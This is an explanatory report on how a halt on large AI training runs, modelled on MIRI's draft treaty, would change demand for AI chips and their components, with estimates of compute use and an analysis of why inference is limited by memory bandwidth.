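# Inference Chips and the Product Mix Chip Suppliers Would Face Under a Halt on AI Training

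## What is a training-only halt, and what goes into an AI chip?

A training-only halt bans AI training runs above a set size but allows smaller runs and the continued use of existing models. No country has adopted one. Researchers have drafted several versions, mostly because they fear that later generations of AI could become catastrophically dangerous, and because those generations are easiest to stop during training.

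More than a billion people use AI, and they could keep using it under a training-only halt. The specialised data-centre chips that process their requests would still age and fail, and would need replacing. The questions for chip suppliers are how much of their business would remain, and whether companies that only run models would order the same hardware as companies that also train them.

### Training, post-training and inference

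A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with a program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In training, the developer sets these numbers by feeding the model text, measuring the error in each prediction, and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Pre-training, the stage that builds the model from scratch, takes an enormous amount of text.

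Post-training adjusts a model after pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer changes the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs, without changing its parameters. The chip first processes the prompt (prefill), then generates the answer token by token (decode).

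Engineers count all this work in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token of training text, and inference takes two operations per parameter for every token read or written. Training a model of 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^24 operations, performed once. Running the model takes only 140 billion operations per token, but the total grows with use and matches the training computation after roughly 7 trillion tokens.

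Training and inference also differ sharply in how much hardware they need. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the standard AI chip) to train and then run on a cluster of only a few. But those few GPUs run a single copy of the model. A service with hundreds of millions of users runs many copies at once, so inference can fill data centres too.

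Reinforcement learning is a form of training, but much of its computation goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which the chip runs as ordinary inference. Whether a halt covers that computation therefore depends partly on how the law defines training.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed draft is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a full treaty text published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI built with current methods would probably end in catastrophe. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and the rules for a training run would depend on how many operations it uses.

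| Activity | Size in FLOP | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New training | Above 10^24 | Ban |
| Post-training, including any further training of models older than the agreement | Above 10^23 | Ban |
| Training and post-training under those ceilings | Above 10^22 | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Small training runs | Up to 10^22 | No oversight |
| Running models that already exist | Any | Legal |

The second row matters a good deal for chip demand. Companies could keep their most powerful existing models and adapt them to new uses, but could not use frontier-scale training to improve them. The technical body administering the agreement could also grant exceptions, such as for self-driving vehicles or medical technology, and some of the exempted training runs could exceed 10^24 FLOP.

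These ceilings are low. Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia GPU, would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. At the same rate, a thousand H100s would reach 10^24, the upper ceiling, in about twelve days. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts the cost of such a run at around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, an openly released Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much computation. According to MIRI's *Summary*, about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The draft would therefore limit new training to less than a tenth of the computation GPT-4 needed, rather than freeze it at its present scale.

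The team's reason is that nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model requires. It also expected the agreement to take a year or two to come into effect, and developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. According to one estimate the team relies on, the computation needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year.

Letting people keep running old models is partly a practical choice. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations. The developers of many of them had released the weights publicly, so no government could stop people from using those models. The permission also rests on a judgement that existing models are not yet catastrophically dangerous. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, argues that if a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor inference too, down to small clusters. If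 they could not trust the monitoring, the last resort would be to switch chips off. By his argument, a halt that came too late might have to restrict inference as well as training, and most of the demand for inference chips depends on inference remaining permitted.

None of this has government backing. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not exist, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) places such international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Actual diplomacy has been much more modest, and neither of two recent agreements between the United States and China limits training. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge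 of military AI* (2026) reports that their leaders agreed in November that humans should stay involved in major military decisions.

### Other designs stop other things

Proposals to limit training set thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, according to a review in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Under the treaty the paper recommends, crossing the threshold would trigger audits, and regulators would pause development only if they found the risks unacceptable. Chip buyers might notice little change under such a treaty.

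Some designs limit inference directly. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a training limit of 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times looser than MIRI's, and adds a limit of 10^20 operations per second on running a model. That is about the speed of 100,000 H100s, so it would affect only the very largest deployments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes caps on chip production among its tools, which could hold down a supplier's sales regardless of demand. The MIRI draft's central prohibition is on training, but it also has rules on large chip clusters and on tracking new chips.

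The two American bills on the subject, both from Senator Bernie Sanders, take a different approach. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards. It covers sites that operate models as well as sites that develop them, and it would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. For a chip supplier, this is close to the reverse of a training-only halt, because developers could keep training in their existing data centres while sales of new chips for any purpose would fall.

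Sanders announced the other bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar say the bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator was running. They define superintelligence by what a system can do and give no figure for computation, so the bill's effect on chip orders would depend heavily on what the regulator counted as advanced.

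The MIRI draft is the best basis for estimating what suppliers would lose, because it includes numbers. A higher ceiling would leave more training demand in place, while restricting inference as well would reduce total chip demand further.

### Inside an accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known. Others, such as Google's TPU, are custom chips, or ASICs, which suit one company's work or one kind of work. An assembled accelerator contains several pieces of silicon from different countries, though it looks like a single component on a circuit board.

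The **logic die** does the calculating. On an H100 it is a rectangle of silicon a little over 8 square centimetres, with 80 billion transistors. American companies design most such dies, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). A node is a generation of the manufacturing process, named in nanometres, and the newest nodes are called the leading edge. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds.

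The die has a small amount of very fast memory, called SRAM. An H100's main on-die cache holds 50 megabytes, whereas the 70-billion-parameter model above fills 70 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter. The parameters therefore have to sit off the die, and the chip has to fetch them constantly.

To make **high-bandwidth memory**, or HBM, a manufacturer stacks memory dies and connects them vertically through the silicon. The finished stacks sit right beside the logic die. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten count only three producers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

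**Advanced packaging** joins the logic die to the memory stacks. In TSMC's process, CoWoS, both sit on a thin layer of dense wiring, which sits on a larger base called a substrate. Koopmanschap and Barten find no current alternative of comparable scale or yield. Taiwan therefore earns money from both the die and the assembly of the same accelerator.

**Board memory** is conventional, unstacked DRAM that sits outside the package, usually attached to the general-purpose processor that feeds the accelerators. Some cheaper accelerators have no HBM and use a graphics version of this DRAM instead. The same three firms dominate this market too, so a South Korean company that lost HBM orders could win back some of the revenue in conventional DRAM.

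**Network links** connect the accelerators within a rack and across the building. American companies, including Nvidia and Broadcom, design much of the equipment, but TSMC makes most of the switch chips inside it.

Japan's share is less visible because Japanese firms mostly supply other manufacturers. Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco make silicon wafers. JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography depends on, and Tokyo Electron makes the machines that apply it. Disco makes tools that grind and cut finished wafers, including those for the very thin dies in memory stacks. Ibiden makes substrates, and Advantest makes the machines that test logic and memory chips before they ship. Besides ASML, the Netherlands has ASM International, which makes tools that deposit thin films on wafers, and BE Semiconductor, which makes tools that bond dies together.

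This concentration matters to Koopmanschap and Barten because inspectors could enforce a halt by watching only a handful of plants. It also means that very few companies would bear a fall in orders. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that political obstacles might prevent Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips, from signing their agreement. They suggest an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections.

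### Buying less and buying different things

A halt could hurt a supplier in two ways. Buyers might order fewer chips in total (the volume effect), and they might change the proportions of different chips they order (the mix effect).

In a hypothetical market, suppliers sell a premium accelerator with eight HBM stacks for $30,000 and a basic one with a single kit of conventional memory for $10,000. Without a halt, buyers order 50 of each. Under a halt, they order 80 chips, 30 premium and 50 basic. An intermediate step in which buyers order 40 of each separates the effect of fewer orders from the effect of a different mix.

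| | No halt | 80 chips, old proportions | 80 chips, new proportions | Volume effect | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator revenue | $2.0m | $1.6m | $1.4m | −$0.4m | −$0.2m |
| Logic dies (one per chip) | 100 | 80 | 80 | −20 | 0 |
| HBM stacks | 400 | 320 | 240 | −80 | −80 |
| Conventional memory kits | 50 | 40 | 50 | −10 | +10 |

Although the suppliers in this market all have the same customers, the HBM maker loses 40% of its unit sales, the die maker loses 20%, and the maker of conventional memory loses none. A forecast based only on the total number of chips would have put the loss at 20% for all three.

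The split between the mix and volume effects depends slightly on the order of the steps. If the proportions change before the total does, the mix effect on accelerator revenue is $0.25 million and the volume effect is $0.35 million, but the sum is the same. The example also holds prices fixed, though a real halt would probably change them. With fewer buyers competing for scarce HBM, its price could fall along with its sales. The example compares a halt with no halt, not with the year before. Because the market is growing so fast, a supplier could lose a large part of its expected orders to a halt and still report higher revenue than a year earlier.

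## How much demand for AI chips would survive?

Most AI chips now in use would stay in use. A halt that stopped only the final training runs behind new models would idle roughly 2 to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity, while one that also stopped research and large-scale reinforcement learning would idle about a quarter. These figures are projections based on data from a handful of companies. New orders, which suppliers depend on for revenue, could fall much further than use, at least for some months, because buyers with spare chips can put off buying more. Whether orders recovered would depend mainly on how fast inference kept growing once the models stopped improving.

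### Who uses the world's AI compute

The research group Epoch AI measures AI computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so the measure ignores differences in memory. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

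Frontier labs, the developers of the most advanced models, used only part of this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the five largest.

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
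| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the operating total if installation takes three months and 51% if it takes six. Epoch AI thinks the five labs together probably used less than half.

Some of these estimates are firmer than others. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the number of chips from that capacity, the mix of GPUs Nvidia was selling and the electricity each type draws. As a check, it also makes an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and the going rent for a GPU, which gives 1.64 million, close to the first result. The estimate for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models,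 relies mostly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much capacity it thought Anthropic had.

At Google and Meta, the lab's chips are hard to separate from the parent company's. Google's parent puts about half of its AI compute in the cloud business, but that half includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of Google's total at 32 to 67%.

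The remaining compute goes to smaller developers, companies running openly released models, and systems other than language models. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on sites such as Instagram, used perhaps half of Meta's chips in mid-2025. A training-only halt would allow much of this work to continue, although some of it includes large training runs.

### How the labs divide their compute

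AI labs use at least as much compute for research and development as for serving customers. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after R&D took the larger share the year before. Epoch AI also compiled spending figures for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from press reports and stock-exchange filings.

The newest evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 for a planned stock-market listing. The company's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) attributes less than a third of this expense to serving customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions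 in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of the tokens sold to customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the total.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8bn | about $8bn | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $6.5bn (remainder) | $2.4bn | 73% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% |
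| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% |

The 73% is approximate because the accounting cost of sales may not match the chips' workload exactly. Kahn gives a higher figure, $9.7 billion, for R&D computing and infrastructure, but that exceeds Anthropic's entire compute bill. R&D World gives almost the same number, $9.74 billion, for Anthropic's total R&D spending, so Kahn's figure presumably includes salaries and other costs.

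MiniMax and Z.ai are too small to affect world demand much. Anthropic is large, but the share of its compute that serves customers has been shrinking. Kahn reports that Anthropic's total cost of serving tokens rose 135% in a year, which implies that it spent about $1.0 billion on serving them in the first half of 2025, or 44% of its compute bill. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over the same year, yet its spending on research compute grew faster than its spending on inference.

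Only a minority of R&D compute goes to final training runs, which a training threshold most obviously targets. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of the final runs behind each company's released models, including post-training. They divided the operations in each run by the number a GPU completes in an hour, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released.

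Those percentages have wide margins of error. Denain and Wu had to guess how busy each company kept its GPUs, and they assumed that most training ran at 15 to 35% of the GPUs' theoretical speed. About 40% of MiniMax's total comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares.

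They also caution that they measured spending rather than operations, and that research jobs keep chips less busy than final runs do. But spending is the more useful measure for estimating how many chips a halt would free, because a GPU that sits idle while a researcher fixes a bug is still unavailable to anyone else.

### What a halt would idle

A **narrow halt** stops only the final training runs. A **broad halt** also stops the research leading up to them, including large-scale reinforcement learning. The share of world compute idled by a broad halt is the labs' share of world compute times the fraction of their compute that goes to R&D. The share idled by a narrow halt is that figure times the final runs' share of R&D compute, here 10 to 23%.

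| Labs' share of world compute | R&D share of labs' compute | Idle under a narrow halt | Idle under a broad halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 50% | 2–4% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 2–6% | 25% |
| 38% | 70% | 3–6% | 27% |
| 50% | 70% | 3–8% | 35% |

The 50/50 row is the central estimate. The 70% rows apply Anthropic's early 2026 division of compute to every lab. A 70% share is probably too high for OpenAI, and the other labs' shares are unknown.

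The labs' share of world compute is from the end of 2025, so it is probably too low for any halt that could begin now. OpenAI was quadrupling its compute each year while the world's stock tripled, and Anthropic was probably growing even faster. If both grew at OpenAI's pace through 2026 and the other three labs grew only as fast as the world's stock, the five labs' share would rise from 38% to about 44%. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic alone go from 20% of world compute to about 80% within five years. A later halt would therefore idle a larger share of the world's chips.

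The table also leaves out training by everyone outside the five labs. If those users used a tenth of their compute for training runs that a halt would cover, the idle share would rise by another five or six percentage points.

However, even a broad halt would spare some research. Governments would probably want safety work to continue, although it uses little compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports a figure for one week at a single company. Exempting that share of R&D would lower the central estimate only from 25% to 23.5%.

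The MIRI draft would probably come close to a broad halt in practice, although on paper it falls between the two cases because it would still allow many experiments below its ceiling of 10^24 operations. Labs run many of their experiments to decide how to build the next large model, and a lab that could not build one would have less reason to pay for them. Some researchers would turn to getting more out of small runs, which would keep part of the R&D fleet in use. Anthropic writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its figures, including those for compute allocation, would shift if developers coordinated to slow down.

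### From idle chips to lost orders

Much of the freed hardware could move to inference quickly. Labs already shift accelerators between research and serving customers, and reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. Companies can also rent whole data centres from each other. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

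Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would do much of this reshuffling. Epoch AI calculates that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from companies like these. If a lab stopped renting chips for research, the owner would look for another customer before ordering more chips.

The faster the surviving uses grew, the sooner they would take up the spare chips. Suppose the world's stock is 100 units on the day a broad halt begins, with 75 in surviving uses and 25 left idle. If the surviving uses grew 2.5-fold a year, they would fill all 100 units in a little under four months. That rate is the middle of the range Epoch AI gives for growth in world computing capacity, two- to threefold a year. If inference grew only 1.5-fold a year, filling the idle units would take eight and a half months.

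The table below shows the resulting orders for new capacity. It assumes that the stock was growing 2.5-fold a year before the halt, so buyers added 60 units in the previous year. It also assumes that the idle share under a narrow halt is 4% and that buyers use every spare chip before ordering more. It ignores the replacement of old chips.

| Case | Annual growth of surviving uses | Spare chips last | Orders, year 1 | Orders, year 2 |
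|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 2.5× | – | 150 | 375 |
| Narrow halt | 2.5× | 2 weeks | 140 | 360 |
| Narrow halt | 1.5× | 5 weeks | 44 | 72 |
| Broad halt | 2.5× | 4 months | 88 | 281 |
| Broad halt | 1.5× | 8½ months | 13 | 56 |
| Broad halt | 1.25× | 15½ months | 0 | 17 |

If inference keeps growing at the same pace, a broad halt would cut first-year orders by 42% compared with no halt, although it would idle only a quarter of the chips. The gap would narrow to 25% in the second year and stay there. First-year orders would still be 88 units, up from 60 the year before the halt. Spending would rise by only about 12% over the same period, because each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year.

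Slower inference growth reduces chip orders far more than the halt itself does. A narrow halt with 1.5-fold inference growth leads to fewer first-year orders than a broad halt with 2.5-fold growth. A halt's effect on inference growth could therefore matter more to a chip supplier than whether the halt covers research.

The model treats training and inference as growing at the same rate before the halt, but at individual labs they have not. Anthropic's compute bill rose by $6.6 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and inference accounted for only about a fifth of the increase. OpenAI's cloud bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, while its spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, so inference accounted for roughly two thirds of the increase. If the rest of the industry resembled Anthropic, a halt would remove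 a larger share of new orders than the table suggests.

Existing contracts would soften the drop in demand for the first months. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. It owes much of this whether or not anyone uses the capacity. Cloud companies that counted on those payments would have some reason to go through with their own chip orders.

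That protection has limits. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's customers can mostly reduce their use or leave at short notice, and that the company had about $131 billion on hand. Anthropic could meet its commitments only if revenue kept growing fast. A government ban might also give both sides grounds to renegotiate.

### Would inference keep growing?

There is good evidence of unmet demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages because the company lacked servers. GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic buying up capacity.

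Labs choose to create part of this shortage by reserving compute for model development. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Podcast Digest's unofficial summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, quotes him as saying that the company will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if that makes it harder to serve customers. A broad halt would release that reserve, and some customers who now hit limits would use it immediately.

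Lower prices could bring in more demand. If a halt freed a quarter of the world's chips, the surviving uses would have to grow by a third to occupy them. Prices would need to drop by 25% to produce that growth, assuming customers' total spending stayed the same. The digest describes Anthropic's price cut for its Opus 4.5 model as a deliberate bet on the Jevons paradox, the tendency of total consumption to rise when something becomes cheaper to use.

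The longer record on cost is harder to interpret. *How Amazon, Google, Broadcom, and Anthropic Are Rewriting the Rules* cites MIT FutureTech estimates that the price per token falls five- to tenfold a year for frontier models, while the cost of running them at frontier level rises three- to eighteenfold. Both can be true because better performance has required many more tokens. For instance, a coding agent that works for an hour reads and writes far more text than a chatbot answering one question.

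A halt would interrupt both trends. No new generation of large models would arrive to use more tokens, and engineers would keep making the old ones more efficient, so the same work would need fewer chips. But part of the fall in cost comes from new models. The digest of Rao's interview describes a threefold reduction in serving cost as normal for a new generation, and a halt would end most of those reductions. Users who wanted better results from a frozen model would also have few options apart from running it longer or running several copies on one problem, and both take more inference.

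It is less certain whether people would want more of a frozen model. Rao says that even consumers switch immediately when a new Opus model comes out, because they want the best. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when demand for coding and agents was growing especially fast. Revenue growth slowed to 45% over three months in the third quarter, when Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had lost ground to competitors' models.

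This is weaker evidence for a collapse than it may seem, because customers who left Anthropic for a better model elsewhere still needed chips, and under a halt no lab could pull ahead with a new frontier model. Growth of 45% in three months is also equivalent to more than fourfold growth a year. That growth comes both from people finding new uses for existing models and from models gaining new abilities. A halt would remove most of the second source, but the revenue figures cannot be used to separate the two, because no major lab has gone long without releasing a better model.

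If growth did stop, replacement orders would not make up for the lost sales for years. The world's stock of chips tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was less than a year old when the year ended. If chips last five years, little of that stock would wear out before about 2030. After that, a constant stock of 100 units would need 20 replacements a year, about a third of the orders in the last year before the halt. Owners might also keep chips longer, since running a frozen model would not require ever faster hardware. If chips lasted eight years, replacement orders would fall to 12.5 units a year. Better energy efficiency in new chips would encourage earlier replacement, since an owner short of electricity could serve more users by replacing old hardware.

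Investors could pull back, reducing chip orders, before any of this affected usage. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that the largest labs' building plans cost far more than their current profits and possibly more than they can raise themselves. It finds financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for Anthropic. But investors have been funding AI on the expectation that models will keep improving. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, which a broad halt would largely rule out. Investor confidence was already shaky without a halt. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI computing, fell more than 30% in October 2026 as investors compared infrastructure spending with revenue, according to EconoTimes.

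An optimist could reasonably expect a short dip. Customers waiting for capacity would take up the chips freed from training within months, lower prices would bring in new uses, and orders would return to about three quarters of what they would have been without a halt, enough for suppliers to keep growing. A pessimist would argue that customers are ordering chips today mostly because they expect better models. Without those models, inference growth would fall to 1.5-fold a year or less, the freed chips would cover most of a year's needs, and frightened lenders would cancel projects that customers might eventually have filled.

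Inference would have to grow about 2.1-fold under a broad halt, or about 1.7-fold under a narrow one, for first-year orders to match the previous year's 60 units. Anthropic's spending on inference grew 2.35-fold in the year to mid-2026, with better models arriving throughout. Growth could therefore slow somewhat under a narrow halt before suppliers' orders fell, but only very slightly under a broad one. Under a broad halt, a year of falling orders seems more likely than not, even if growth resumes afterwards.

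## Why does running a model strain a chip differently from training one?

Training is usually limited by how fast a chip can calculate. When the chip runs a model to generate answers, it spends most of its time fetching data from memory, and much of its calculating power sits idle. A company that only ran models would gain less from a faster processor and more from larger, faster memory. The exception is prefill, the stage when the model reads the prompt, which uses a chip in much the same way as training.

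### Operations per byte

A chip has to fetch a number from memory before it can calculate with it. The arithmetic intensity of a task is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. Each chip has a corresponding ratio, its peak operations per second divided by its memory bandwidth (the bytes its memory can deliver per second). If a task's intensity is below the chip's ratio, memory bandwidth limits its speed, and if it is above, computation does. Engineers call this the roofline rule, after the graph of speed against intensity, which slopes upwards and then goes flat. The rule assumes that the chip fetches the next data while it computes with the current data, so a task takes as long as the slower of the two jobs.

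NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that speed applies only to matrices in which half the entries are zero. For ordinary matrices the peak is about 990 trillion. The memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which puts the balance point at about 295 operations per byte. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, gives 298 because it rounds the speed up.

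Decoding for a single user falls far short of that. To generate one token, the chip reads every parameter and uses each for one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes, so the chip performs about one operation per byte read.

Llama 3 8B, for example, is a small model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and its weights fill 16 gigabytes. To generate one token for a lone user, an H100 has to read all the weights, which takes 4.8 milliseconds, and do the arithmetic, which takes 0.016 milliseconds. The user could get at most about 210 tokens per second, and the chip's arithmetic units would be busy 0.3% of the time.

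The remedy is batching, in which the chip reads the weights once to generate a token for each of many users. Each added user requires more arithmetic but no more reading of weights. At 295 users the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, 4.8 milliseconds, and computation starts to become the limit.

Using 8-bit numbers throughout barely changes the break-even batch of 295, because the chip reads the weights in half the time but also calculates twice as fast. If a company stores the weights in 8 bits but keeps the arithmetic at 16 bits, the break-even batch falls to about 148.

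Newer chips have not changed the balance much at 16 bits. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, a guide from the Belgian chip research institute imec, puts Nvidia's B200 at about 280 operations per byte. Over the longer run, though, memory bandwidth has fallen behind computing speed. Ma and Patterson's *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reports that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold.

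### Why 295 users are rarely enough

The calculation so far leaves out the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation. The chip rereads the whole cache each time the model generates a new token. All users share the same weights, but each has a separate cache, so a larger batch means more caches to read.

Llama 3 8B's cache takes up 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, based on the dimensions imec lists for the model. Adding a user to the batch adds about 0.016 milliseconds of arithmetic, which is as long as it takes to read a cache of 420 tokens. If the average conversation is longer than 420 tokens, each extra user adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so no batch is large enough to make computation the limit.

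Larger models do more arithmetic for each cached token, so they can handle longer conversations before this happens. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives cache sizes of 327 kilobytes per token for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. By the same calculation, their crossing points are about 1,500 and 5,600 tokens. Many conversations are longer. In a sample of reasoning problems from *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (Arif, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), 45% of the answers alone were longer than 5,000 tokens.

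Memory often fills up before the batch gets that large. An H100 with Llama 3 8B loaded has 64 gigabytes left for caches. If every conversation is 8,000 tokens long, each one's cache takes about one gigabyte, so only 61 fit. Generating one token for each conversation takes 24 milliseconds, almost all of it spent reading from memory, because the arithmetic takes little more than one millisecond.

Developers can design models with smaller caches. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, compresses its cache to 70 kilobytes per token, about a seventh of Llama 3.1 405B's. But it is also a mixture-of-experts model, which raises the break-even batch for a different reason.

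A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. This saves arithmetic but scatters the users in a batch across different experts. *The qs Inequality* (2026) gives the average number of tokens per expert as the batch size times the share of experts used for each token. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses 8 of 256 experts per token, so a batch of 32 users gives each expert one token on average. Giving each expert 295 tokens would require a batch of about 9,400 users.

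Real chips need even larger batches. *FORGE* (2026) reports that on an H100, the largest expert layers in DeepSeek-V3.2 used half of the chip's computing capacity only at about 512 tokens per expert, which implies a batch of roughly 16,000 tokens. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) reports a test of a Qwen3 model on older A100 GPUs, which needed between 256 and 512 tokens per expert to run efficiently. A batch of 821 tokens gave most experts fewer than 200 each.

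*LatentMoE* (Elango, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement at 1,418 tokens per expert for a Qwen3 model on Nvidia's newer GB200. But its formula counts each 4-bit number as a full byte, and correcting this lowers the requirement to about 430. That is not far above the few hundred tokens the paper describes as typical when users are waiting for a reply.

A popular service can gather thousands of users into one batch by spreading the model over dozens of GPUs. But every user in a larger batch waits longer for each token, so services that sell fast replies keep their batches small and leave much of each chip's computing power unused.

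### What happens on real chips

*Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models, of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on an H100. Decode took 95 to 97% of the running time even with the largest batches that fitted in memory. For one model, raising the batch size from 1 to 256 increased throughput only 34-fold.

Recasens and colleagues traced this plateau to attention, the step in which the model reads its KV cache, though earlier researchers had often attributed such plateaus to a lack of computing power. Attention performed between 0.5 and 1 operation per byte at every batch size, and the processor spent over half of its cycles in that step waiting for data. The models they tested are old, and newer ones perform more operations on each cached byte. In Llama 3 8B, four attention heads share each cache entry, which raises the ratio to about four operations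 per byte, still far below 295.

Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate text before they answer, so they spend even more of their time on decode, over 99% in measurements by Arif and colleagues. When the researchers let 10,000 requests run at once on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, the caches filled the memory almost immediately. The software then had to evict unfinished requests and often recompute their caches later. Two of the four researchers, including Arif, work for Micron, which sells HBM and benefits from such a finding, but the result fits the arithmetic above.

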